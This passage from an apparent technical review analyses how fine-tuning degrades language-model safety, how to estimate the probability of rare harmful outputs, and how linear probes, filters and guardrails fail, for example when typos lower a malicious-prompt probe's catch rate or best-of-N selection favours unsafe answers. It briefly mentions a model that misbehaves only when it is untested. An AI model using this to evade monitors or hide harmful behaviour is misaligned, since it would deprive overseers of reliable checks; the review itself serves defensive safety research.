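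If training takes very small steps, the weights θ change at the rate −g. This rate itself changes as g changes along the path, which gives an acceleration of H·g. After a short time t,

θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −t·g + ½t²·H·g

The term −t·g hardly moves the weights along the sensitive directions, because the gradient starts out at right angles to them. The acceleration does move them, and its contribution, weighted by F^½, has a length of at least ½γt². Safety loss is half the square of this length, so

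safety loss ≥ ½·(½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time would therefore multiply the damage by 16.

A model with two weights, x and y, shows the effect. Let the fine-tuning loss be −x − xy and the safety loss 50y², and start at (0, 0). The fine-tuning gradient is (−1 − y, −x), which is (−1, 0) at the start, so the first step goes purely along x and does no harm. But once x has grown, the gradient has a y component. The weights follow the equations

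dx/dt = 1 + y and dy/dt = x

and the solution is y = cosh(t) − 1, or about t²/2 for small t. The safety loss is about 0.00125 at t = 0.1 and about 15 at t = 1, almost 12,000 times as much. A developer who checked only the first gradient would have expected no damage at all.

### When the safe weights lie on a curve

The theorem behind this law covers only training without any defence. In the two-weight example, a developer who removes the y component from every update keeps y at 0, and the safety loss never rises. Projecting every update in this way still works when the fine-tuning loss is curved, although a check at the start of training does not. The projection fails only if the sensitive directions change during training.

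They do turn if the safety loss is 50(y − x²/2)² instead. The safe weights now lie on the curve y = x²/2. At the start, y is still the only sensitive direction, and a fixed projection holds it at 0 while the safe curve rises away. A developer can also recompute the protected direction along the way. These are the safety losses by the time x reaches 1:

| Defence | Safety loss at x = 1 |
|---|---|
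| None | 0.37 |
| Fixed projection | 12.5 |
| Direction computed 10 times, at equal intervals of x | 0.125 |
| Direction computed 100 times | 0.00125 |

The fixed projection does far more damage than no defence because ordinary training happens to bend in nearly the same way as the safe curve. Recomputing the direction solves the problem for the same reason that many small linearisations predict training better than a single large one. Springer and colleagues partly accept this, since they write that the path returns to sensitive regions unless the projection tracks them.

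The example also shows a gap in the proof of the fourth-power law. All three conditions hold at the start with the same values as before, yet without any defence the safety loss at t = 0.1 is about 0.000000008, not 0.00125. The proof subtracts a remainder of order t³, which for small t is larger than the t⁴ term, so it doesn't guarantee any damage. An appendix allows the sensitive directions to turn, but only if the coupling γ outweighs the turning, and has the same problem with the remainder. Damage can grow with the fourth power of training time, but contrary to the paper's claim, the three conditions don't make this inevitable.

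### What the experiments test

Springer and colleagues estimated F from the gradients on 100 safe answers. In every layer, a few directions had most of the curvature, which supports the condition that safety depends on few directions. Guo and colleagues measured the same pattern. They compared the 64 sharpest directions in each part of the network and found that the sharpest one accounted for 49% of their total curvature for refusals and 27% for science questions.

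Springer and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. A language model rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Random Alpaca instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
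| Maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca instructions chosen to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Although the text says that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, two of the scores for Llama with LoRA didn't rise.

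For each fine-tuned model, Springer and colleagues also computed an overlap score, dᵀFd, where d is the total change in the weights and F is a matrix computed before fine-tuning. With full fine-tuning, the score was clearly higher for the bad advice and the openly harmful answers than for the harmless datasets. It didn't clearly separate the Alpaca instructions chosen to weaken safety from harmless data. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harm. They suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, which would make F less reliable.

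The overlap score is twice the quadratic estimate of safety loss, so these results test whether that estimate tracks harm. Because the score is computed from the finished weights, it can't show how training reached them. A gradient that pointed at the sensitive directions from the first step could produce the same value. The experiments don't measure the first gradient's overlap or γ, or how damage grows with time, and they don't test a projection defence. Springer and colleagues say that second-order analysis still takes too much computation. But measuring the coupling in a small model looks feasible, because H·g is a single Hessian-vector product, the operation Zhang and Wang used to correct attribution patching.

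Guo and colleagues came closer to testing the role of the first gradient. They chose the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least aligned with those of harmful examples. After training on these, the Llama model complied with 54.2% of harmful requests, compared with 83.0% after training on random examples. Low initial overlap reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. The remaining damage could be due to curvature, or to an ordinary first-order effect, since the overlap was low but not zero.

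The timing of the damage doesn't show whether the fourth-power law holds either. The delayed misalignment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* fits the law, but it also fits many other curves. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment mostly rose smoothly as the training loss fell. They plotted misalignment against loss rather than time, so their curves can't test the law.

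### Small weight changes can still spill over

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that keeping the weights close to their original values is not a sufficient defence. It limits how far the fine-tuning path can curve, but curvature is only part of the problem.

Let r be the size of the errors that fine-tuning has to correct on its few examples, and σ the fastest rate at which the outputs on those examples can change with the weights. To correct the errors, the weights have to move a distance of at least r/σ. Gradient descent moves them roughly within the directions spanned by the examples' own gradients. Let κ be the slowest rate, over all of those directions, at which the outputs on some other set of inputs change. Then, leaving out a constant,

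typical change on the other inputs ≥ κ·r/σ

where "typical" means the root of the average squared change. For example, if r = 1, σ = 10 and κ = 5, the weights may move by only 0.1, but the outputs on the other inputs change by 0.5. If both rates are a hundred times higher, the weights may move by only 0.001, and the change elsewhere is still 0.5. What counts is the ratio of the two rates.

This spillover can occur without curvature. The proof assumes that the network stays close to its linearised version, so a first-order forecast could predict the effect. The result also suggests that first-order defences are right to target the directions in which the weights move, which a projection changes but a penalty on distance may not. The theorem assumes squared loss, plain gradient descent and few examples. Its bound weakens as the number of examples grows, because κ depends on the least affected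 direction. Awasthi and colleagues checked the theorem on linear and simple nonlinear models, not on language models. Because the theorem concerns an average over inputs, it doesn't show whether rare inputs change more than common ones.

### Better directions and fresher ones

There is evidence that safety's sensitivity shifts during fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues found that after training on 100 harmless examples, the sharpest curvature for safety in one part of the last layer had grown by a factor of 11.2, compared with only 1.2 for science questions. They did not measure whether the sensitive directions had changed, but a defence that relies on measurements from before training could easily go out of date.

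Gradient surgery, as in SafeGrad, is well suited to protecting safety behaviour during fine-tuning because a developer can compute a new safety gradient at every step. In the comparison by Seth and colleagues, it gave refusal rates of 89% to 95% in the four settings they highlight. The Llama model whose rate had fallen to 13.6% after training on code reached 89.0% with this defence. AsFT and several other methods did barely better than no defence. However, each result comes from a single run, and some are labelled "SafeGrad/Vaccine", although Vaccine is a different method. The defended models also refused more often than the original models, whose rates were 78% to 80%, so the method did more than preserve existing behaviour.

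But a fixed constraint can also work well if it protects the right directions. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, collect a layer's activations on harmful prompts with safe refusals and find the directions in which they vary most. They rewrite the layer's weights in coordinates along these directions, then freeze the 10% of the new coordinates to which the safety loss is most sensitive. Neither the coordinates nor the frozen set changes during training. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after three passes through a set of maths problems:

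| Method | Attacks that succeeded | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Freezing in the original coordinates | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| Freezing in the new coordinates | 6.9% | 39.0% |
| AsFT | 5.3% | 19.7% |

Freezing only 1% of the new coordinates worked equally well, with 6.8% of attacks succeeding. Some failures of first-order defences therefore probably come from protecting the wrong directions, and choosing better directions can fix those failures without second-order terms. AsFT's results also depended heavily on the setup. It halved maths accuracy here, did not reduce accuracy in the GuardSpace tests, and offered little protection in the comparison by Seth and colleagues.

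However, protecting the model's representation of harm may not be enough. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) examines the effect of fine-tuning on harmless data in guard models, which screen the inputs and outputs of other models. The refusal rate of one guard model, WildGuard, fell from 35% to 5%. Its activations still separated safe from unsafe content as well as before, so the damage was in how the model used that information.

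### Training that takes curvature into account

Guo and colleagues tested a defence that does use curvature, a form of sharpness-aware minimisation. At each step, this method moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. To first order in ρ, the new gradient is

g + ρ·H·g/‖g‖

The extra term contains H·g, the acceleration that bends the path in Springer and colleagues' argument. Training moves against the gradient, so the extra term pushes the weights in the opposite direction to the bend. In the two-weight example with safety loss 50y² and ρ = 0.05, this push happens to cancel the drift almost exactly at t = 0.1. By t = 1 the drift is larger than the push, and the safety loss is about 12, compared with 15 without the extra term.

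The experiments gave a similar picture. Guo and colleagues used an adaptive version of the method on two models that had refused every harmful request in the benchmark after training on 10,000 safety examples. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca and measured how many of the requests succeeded:

| Fine-tuning method | Llama-3.1-8B, 100 examples | Llama-3.1-8B, 5,000 examples | Qwen2.5-7B, 100 examples | Qwen2.5-7B, 5,000 examples |
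|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 67.6% | 67.5% | 57.6% |
| Sharpness-aware | 42.1% | 49.4% | 24.5% | 34.2% |
| LoRA | 11.0% | 31.2% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

Sharpness-aware training helped, but less so on Qwen with more data. LoRA, which doesn't use curvature, protected both models much better. Springer and colleagues call for a method that tracks the directions safety depends on and limits acceleration into them. Sharpness-aware training flattens the fine-tuning loss in every direction, so it isn't a fair test of their remedy.

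A developer may not need such a method if the damage is easy to repair. After 100 harmless examples had broken the models' refusals, ten safety examples brought the success rate of harmful requests back to 0%, and after 5,000 harmless examples, fifty were enough. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models could still recognise harmful requests and had only stopped refusing them. But their benchmark consists of recognisably harmful requests, so the repair might not extend to rare ones that look different.

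## Estimating the probability of rare harmful outputs

A developer who has monitored, steered and fine-tuned a model still needs to know how often it will produce harmful outputs, including ones that never appeared in testing. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, an output with a probability of one in a million would appear about 2,500 times a day.

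### Why ordinary testing fails

An output with a probability of one in a million appears about once in a million samples, and 37% of tests that large would not contain it at all. Measuring its probability takes even more samples. If the probability is p and the test has n samples, the output appears about np times, give or take √(np), so

relative error ≈ 1/√(np)

An error of 10% requires about 100 appearances, which means 100 million samples.

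Many safety tests use only one answer per request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, took 313 harmful requests, none of which tried to trick the model, and compared one answer per request with 10,000. A language model judged which answers were harmful. The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer:

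| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from mistakes by the judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, even a perfectly safe model would seem to answer 63% of the requests harmfully. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge's error rate was well below that.

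### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws answers from an altered model that produces the harmful output much more often, then corrects for the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability that the real model produces the text x, and q(x) the probability that the altered model does. Each harmful text counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1:

estimate = (1/n)·Σ p(x)/q(x)

where the sum runs over the harmful texts among the n samples. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token, so a developer with access to both models can calculate these weights exactly.

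Suppose the altered model produces the harmful output 10% of the time, and each harmful output has a weight of 0.00001. In 1,000 samples, about 100 are harmful, so the estimated probability is 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million. The number of harmful outputs has a standard deviation of about 9.5, which gives an error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need 100,000 times as many samples to get the same error.

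The estimate is correct on average if the altered model can produce every harmful text that the real one can, but it can be wrong in almost every test. Suppose that half of the one-in-a-million probability comes from direct answers, which the altered model gives in 10% of samples. The other half comes from answers disguised as stories, which it gives once in 100,000 samples. Each disguised answer has a weight of 0.0000005/0.00001, or 0.05. About 99% of tests with 1,000 samples contain no disguised answer, and their estimates are about half the true probability. The other 1% give estimates about 50 times too high.

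When a test misses the disguised answers, the direct answers still produce a steady estimate with an apparent error of only 10%, so the developer cannot tell from the sample that anything is missing. If the altered model never disguises its answers, the estimate stays at half the true value no matter how many samples the developer draws.

### Building the altered model with steering

Angell and colleagues built their altered models by steering. For harmful requests, they found a refusal direction r of length 1 from the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and removed part of each activation's component along it:

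new activation = a − λ·(r·a)·r

The strength λ lies between 0 and 1. To study sycophancy and hallucination, they added a steering vector instead.

Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but it also makes the altered model less like the real one, so the weights vary more and the estimate becomes noisier. Angell and colleagues used two methods to keep the two models similar. One mixes the models' probabilities for each token. The other uses the altered model for only the first few tokens and switches to the real model for the rest, so the probabilities of the later tokens cancel out of the weight. They tried different combinations of settings on 10% of the requests and used the best combination for all the requests.

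Steering can be unreliable on individual inputs, but its errors matter less here because the importance weights use the exact probabilities from both the original and steered models. A poorly chosen direction wastes samples but doesn't change the value the estimate converges to. A linear tool can therefore help a developer sample rare outputs even if it predicts the model's behaviour there badly.

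In the tests, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match ordinary sampling. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would miss such an output 95% of the time.

However, Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against only 10,000 ordinary samples per request, and left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. Estimates far below one in 10,000 are therefore unconfirmed. Some of them were extremely low, but rose sharply when another language model reworded the request. These are the estimates for two requests and for the most harmful of 25 rewordings of each:

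| Request | Model | Original wording | Most harmful rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

Ordinary sampling agreed with the high estimates for reworded requests, so those are credible. The very low estimates may be accurate, or the altered model may have missed the main way the real model gives a harmful answer. The zero for Qwen means only that no sample was harmful. Even an accurate low estimate for one wording is weak evidence that another wording is safe.

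### When the altered model misses part of the tail

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when an altered model covers only some of the harmful outputs. They used a small model that writes children's stories and a classifier that scores toxicity. They tuned the steering method to find stories that scored at least 5, then reused the same samples to estimate the probability of lower scores:

| Minimum toxicity score | Ordinary sampling (about a million stories) | Steering method | Weighted ensemble |
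|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.000044 | 0.000045 | 0.000042 |
| 4.5 | 0.000066 | 0.000053 | 0.000068 |
| 4 | 0.000122 | 0.000078 | 0.000121 |
| 3 | 0.000289 | 0.000121 | 0.000285 |

The altered model concentrated on the most toxic stories and produced too few of the milder ones. By the last row, its estimate was 58% too low. A developer can retune the altered model when the definition of harm changes, but not for a kind of harm that nobody has thought to include.

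The last column shows the method that Liu and colleagues propose, which draws every token from the original model. It pauses partway through writing, sorts the unfinished stories into groups, and gives each group about the same number of continuations. Suppose 98 of 100 unfinished stories look harmless and two look suspicious, and each has a weight of 0.01. The method writes 50 continuations for each group. Each harmless continuation gets a weight of 0.98/50 and each suspicious one gets 0.02/50, so each group's total weight stays the same.

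The estimate is correct on average no matter how the method groups the stories, but poor groupings make it very noisy. When Liu and colleagues grouped stories at random, 91% of runs found no toxic story. The best version grouped stories by their activations early on and by toxicity later. On a prompt with a true probability of about one in 80,000, it needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling.

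The spread of the steering method's estimates on that prompt implies that it needed about 1.6 times as many samples as ordinary sampling, whereas Angell and colleagues found that it needed fewer. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the altered model gave harmful answers less often than the real model in two of three categories of harm, so Liu and colleagues had probably not found good settings for it. The method's savings evidently depend on careful tuning.

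### Estimating a probability without finding an example

Every sampling method has to find at least one harmful output. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives an example where this is infeasible. If a model computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random, nobody can in practice find an input that gives a chosen output. But that output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. A model that behaves harmfully only when it detects that it is in use, and not being tested, could pose a similar problem, because testers might never find an input that triggers the harmful behaviour.

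*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods with and without such a search. The tests used language models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. The models always chose the most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the input. Each method estimated how often a model would output a given token, using about as much compute as running the model on 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) inputs. The true probabilities, measured with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

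Quadratic logit decomposition doesn't need an input that produces the target token. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activation just before the model converts it into logits.
2. Rescale these activation vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
3. Find the shortest vector in the rescaled space for which the target token would win. This gives a direction.
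4. Split each of the n vectors into a part along that direction, a, and the rest, b.
5. Combine every a with every b, which gives n² synthetic vectors, and calculate the share for which the target token wins.

With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion synthetic cases. The method first sorts the values of *a*, so it can count the successes without checking each combination.

The method assumes that a and b are independent. Suppose the model outputs the target token only when both are unusually high, and each is that high on one input in a thousand. The method then estimates a probability of one in a million, but the true probability could be as high as one in a thousand if the same inputs make both high, or zero if they are never high together.

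Rescaling removes the correlation between the parts but doesn't make them independent. Correlation is an average over all inputs, so rare ones barely affect it. If both parts are three standard deviations above average on the same one input in a thousand, those inputs add only about 0.01 to the correlation. The independence assumption can therefore look sound on nearly all the data and still give an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

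Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the tests in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. They point out that language models' activations contain extreme values that can persist after rescaling.

### How the methods ranked

Wu and Hilton found that two forms of importance sampling did best, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. A simple baseline came last. It fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit.

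One form of importance sampling uses a gradient-based linear approximation to estimate how much each possible input token raises the target's logit, and samples the most helpful tokens more often. The approximation fails if the effect depends on a combination of tokens. For example, if the target's logit is high only when the last two input tokens match, no single token may look helpful. The other form takes a random walk through whole inputs and favours those with a high target logit, so it can find such combinations.

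The linear method did better on smaller models and the random walk did better on larger ones. The Alignment Research Center suggests that larger models are harder to approximate as linear functions and depend more on interactions between tokens. These results are fairly direct evidence that relying on linearity can make rare inputs harder to find, although the largest model had only four layers.

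The ranking also depends on how researchers score the estimates. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss:

loss = r − ln(r) − 1, where r = true probability / estimate

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and the importance-sampling methods often gave zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know.

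Parulekar and Liu scored the unadjusted estimates with a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. They also added their own method, which approaches the tail in stages. It starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to making the target token the model's top prediction, varies them and repeats. If a tenth of the activations pass at each of six stages, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

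When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the staged method outperformed all the earlier ones on two of the three models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it usually overestimated, which is usually the better error for a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release. The staged method also has the independence problem, because it draws activations from a fitted distribution that treats their coordinates as independent. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the distribution's tail.

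Working in stages can save a great deal of sampling. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, calculate that a probability of one in 100,000 takes about 100,000 samples in stages, compared with ten million for ordinary sampling with a 10% error. To estimate how often attacks on a language model succeed, they measure how closely activations in a guard model resemble those from known failures. They then correct for imperfect matches:

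P(failure) = P(close match) × precision / recall

Precision is the share of close matches that are real failures, and recall is the share of real failures that match closely. The average error was 2.6%, although the reference probabilities were uncertain by about 28%. Recall is estimated from labelled failures. If these don't include a kind of attack that matches poorly, the recall estimate will be too high and the estimated probability will be too low.

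The Alignment Research Center has since developed a method that uses no samples. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes the method, which passes an approximate probability distribution through a network layer by layer. The method beat ordinary sampling on simple networks with four hidden layers, by a larger margin in the tails than elsewhere. But these networks had random weights, and training may create dependencies that are much harder to approximate.

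### Forecasting from the highest test scores

Another approach uses how close a model came to failing in tests to forecast its failures in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each test prompt an elicitation probability p, the probability that the model responds to it with the harmful behaviour. They convert this into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

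One method plots prompts' scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher, fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, and extends the line to the number of prompts expected in use. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, the far tails of many distributions are nearly straight on such a plot.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻³. If the straight-line trend continues, the exponent halves again with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts should have a probability of 10⁻¹·⁵, or about 3%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 18%. A developer could therefore predict a serious failure before observing one.

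Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, with prompts asking how to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used tests of 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 prompts, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. To save compute, most of these experiments used the probability of one specific harmful text or keyword instead of the probability of any harmful answer, which importance sampling could estimate.

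A bell curve fitted to all the scores underestimated the highest risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. This suggests a simple model can forecast the tail better when researchers fit it to the most extreme scores they have instead of typical ones.

The method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Even when they do, Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecast can go wrong in three ways. Random variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high. If the tail curves, the forecast can be too high or too low. And if a risky kind of prompt is common enough to appear in use but too rare to appear in the test, the forecast will be too low.

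In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and about 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised to extract it. By design, a test set of 44 prompts usually contained no such attack, while a set of 891 standing in for deployment usually contained at least one. A curve fitted to the 44 scores would miss the attacks just as a line does, so the failure comes from missing data rather than linearity.

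Forecasts were also too low on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used toxic messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The method underestimated the highest probability for all 11 models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low. Either a curved tail or a kind of prompt missing from the sample could cause these underestimates.

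Angell and colleagues got good forecasts when they used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the highest risk in the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both parts. Their results therefore give little evidence about how well such forecasts work for kinds of request missing from the test set.

Schwarzer and Niekum address this problem by fine-tuning the model to reduce the forecast's error. During training, they repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set. In the password test, this method cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than six when the model was trained only to lower its risk.

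A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without safeguards, the forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum prevent this by blocking training signals that would raise a prompt's risk. With a version that changes the model as little as possible, forecasts improved on 33 of 40 new sets of toxic WildChat prompts. But they tested the method only on the kinds of prompt used in training, so there is no evidence that it helps with kinds nobody has collected.

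## Whether linear tools miss the same rare cases

Forecasts of rare outputs failed mainly because the test data lacked a whole kind of prompt. Other linear tools often failed for different reasons:

| Tool | What it treats as linear | Main source of failure | Has anyone shown that linearity is the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | The effect of a training example's weight | Large steps, when removing unusual examples | Yes in regression; in deep networks, noise and estimation errors also contribute |
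| Attribution patching | The effect of swapping an activation | Large steps, on ordinary inputs | Yes for identifying names, not for recalling facts |
| Linear probes | The boundary between two classes | Distribution shift | Rarely; nonlinear probes usually do little better |
| Steering vectors | The effect of a push in one fixed direction | Large steps and unsuitable directions, on ordinary inputs | Yes for the size of the effect, only partly for inputs that move the wrong way |
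| Neural tangent kernels | The effect of changing the weights | Large steps, when training builds new features | Yes in small examples, not for rare safety failures |
| First-order constraints on fine-tuning | The set of safe weight changes | Large steps, and prompts unlike the protected ones | Yes in constructed examples, not in language models |
| Estimates of rare outputs | The tail of the risk scores | Rare inputs missing from the sample | No for missing inputs, possibly for curved tails |

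It is one thing for each tool to fail sometimes, and another for all of them to leave safety work blind to the same dangers. The stronger claim needs four premises:

1. The tools' errors concentrate in rare cases.
2. Dangerous behaviour lies in those cases.
3. Evaluations that report averages don't reveal the errors.
4. The tools err together, so one doesn't catch what another misses.

Ordinary testing would find linear tools' errors if they showed up in average results. A developer could also cover the gaps by using several tools at once if the tools erred on different cases.

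### Errors on rare inputs and on ordinary ones

*Long-Tail Theory Under Gaussian Mixtures* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues) uses a simple model of film reviews to show how a linear classifier can get a rare group wrong. Each review's score is its number of positive phrases minus its number of negative ones. Positive reviews cluster around a score of μ, and most negative reviews around −μ. But a few negative reviews praise a film's promise at length before condemning it, and these cluster around 3μ.

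A linear classifier must call everything above a single cut-off positive, so it gets nearly all of the rare group wrong. A classifier that fits a separate cluster to each group can get all three groups right. If half of all reviews are negative, the rare group makes up 10% of those, and the clusters are far apart, the linear classifier is wrong about 5% of the time, almost always on the rare group, even with more training data.

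If the rare kind makes up 0.1% of negative reviews, the linear classifier's overall error is only about 0.05 percentage points higher than the nonlinear one's, even though the linear classifier gets nearly every review of that kind wrong.

This result is the best evidence for the first premise, along with the finding that tenfold errors in influence are possible for only a few points in regression. However, Bolatov and colleagues put the three clusters on one line so that no linear rule could separate them. Activations have thousands of coordinates, so a rare group may well differ from the others in some direction that a linear rule can use.

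Many large errors also occur on ordinary inputs. On some datasets, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the inputs, and attribution patching gave wrong estimates for the same few components across many prompts.

Typing mistakes can make a probe miss more malicious prompts. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe to detect such prompts from Llama-3.1-8B's activation at the last token of the user's message. The probe caught 97.4% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%. When the researchers added about three small mistakes to each message, such as a wrong letter in the last word or a full stop instead of a question mark, the probe caught only 85.4%. They cite an estimate that over 40% of real messages to language models contain typos or grammatical errors.

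A typo rotated the activation at the affected token by 43° to 56° on average, but the effect fell to less than 15% of that size within about ten tokens. The probe did badly because it read the activation too close to the typos. A small neural network that read the same token lost 12.5 percentage points, about as much as the linear probe. With a typo in every second word, a neural network that averaged over the whole message lost 16.8 points, while the linear probe lost 6.9.

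David and colleagues' best remedy was still a linear probe. They added about 30 fixed tokens after the message and retrained the probe to read the activation at the end of those tokens, which cut the loss from 12 points to 0.6. The typing mistakes they used were a stress test, not a sample of real typing, but the results show that common inputs can cause large errors that have little to do with linearity.

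### How selection makes rare errors common

A tool may err on different inputs from those on which the model is dangerous. A training example with high leverage may just be mislabelled. Dangerous behaviour can also be common enough for ordinary tests to find, as when a model complied with most harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

Selection can make the errors of two tools coincide. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a common method for getting better answers from a model. The model writes N answers to a prompt, a safety filter removes those it classifies as unsafe, and a reward model picks the highest-scoring answer from the rest.

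In their constructed example, 39% of answers are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter rejects the other 60%. The safe answers that pass have a true quality of 0.8, and the unsafe ones 0.2. The reward model's score is the true quality plus a random error, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for unsafe ones.

The chosen answer is unsafe 2.3% of the time with N = 1 and 99.96% of the time with N = 8,192. With N = 8,192, about 3,200 safe answers and 80 unsafe ones pass the filter. The average unsafe answer scores well below the average safe one, but the errors on unsafe answers are five times as large as those on safe answers, so the best unsafe score is typically about 2.6 and the best safe score about 1.5.

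Wachi and colleagues also derive a general bound. Suppose that no safe answer can score above some threshold, and that a share ε of all answers are unsafe, pass the filter and score above it. Then

probability of an unsafe choice ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)^N

If ε is 1%, the bound is 63% for 100 answers and 99% for 500. If ε is one in a million, the bound reaches 63% at about a million answers. The filter can therefore be very accurate on average and still fail under enough selection.

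This argument applies to any imperfect score, whether it comes from a linear tool or a large neural network. Linear tools carry the risk when developers use them to select models. A developer who trains many versions of a model and keeps the one that a linear probe scores lowest for deception may end up with the version whose deception the probe misses.

The effect was much smaller in a test on language models. Wachi and colleagues drew up to 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B for each of 714 harmful requests. When the reward model Beaver chose among the answers, the share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% with one answer to 13.4% with 256, but with another reward model, Skywork, it fell to 6.8%. The answers and the filter were the same, so the difference came from how the two reward models ranked the answers. Selecting by score makes rare errors common only when the very highest scores overrate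 unsafe answers more than safe ones.

A selection rule that favours high scores less strongly can limit the damage for any N. But it can't remove unsafe answers that the filter has let through, and with Skywork its result was 8.7%, slightly worse than taking the highest score.

### What an average leaves out

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* reports that old probes raised many more false alarms on updated models, while their AUROC barely changed. AUROC depends on how a probe ranks prompts, not on the threshold. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which is an increase from about 10,000 to about 150,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts.

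The typing mistakes in David and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect. They lowered the AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but the share of malicious prompts caught fell by 12 percentage points. In this case, even a new threshold couldn't restore the original performance.

But these errors aren't hard to find. A developer can count the alarms at the threshold in use, or estimate their rate from the mean and spread of the scores on stored harmless prompts. In the first phase of the update tests, that estimate flagged 91.8% of the cases where the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89.8% of the rest. A check based on AUROC flagged only 1.9% of the cases where the rate had changed that much.

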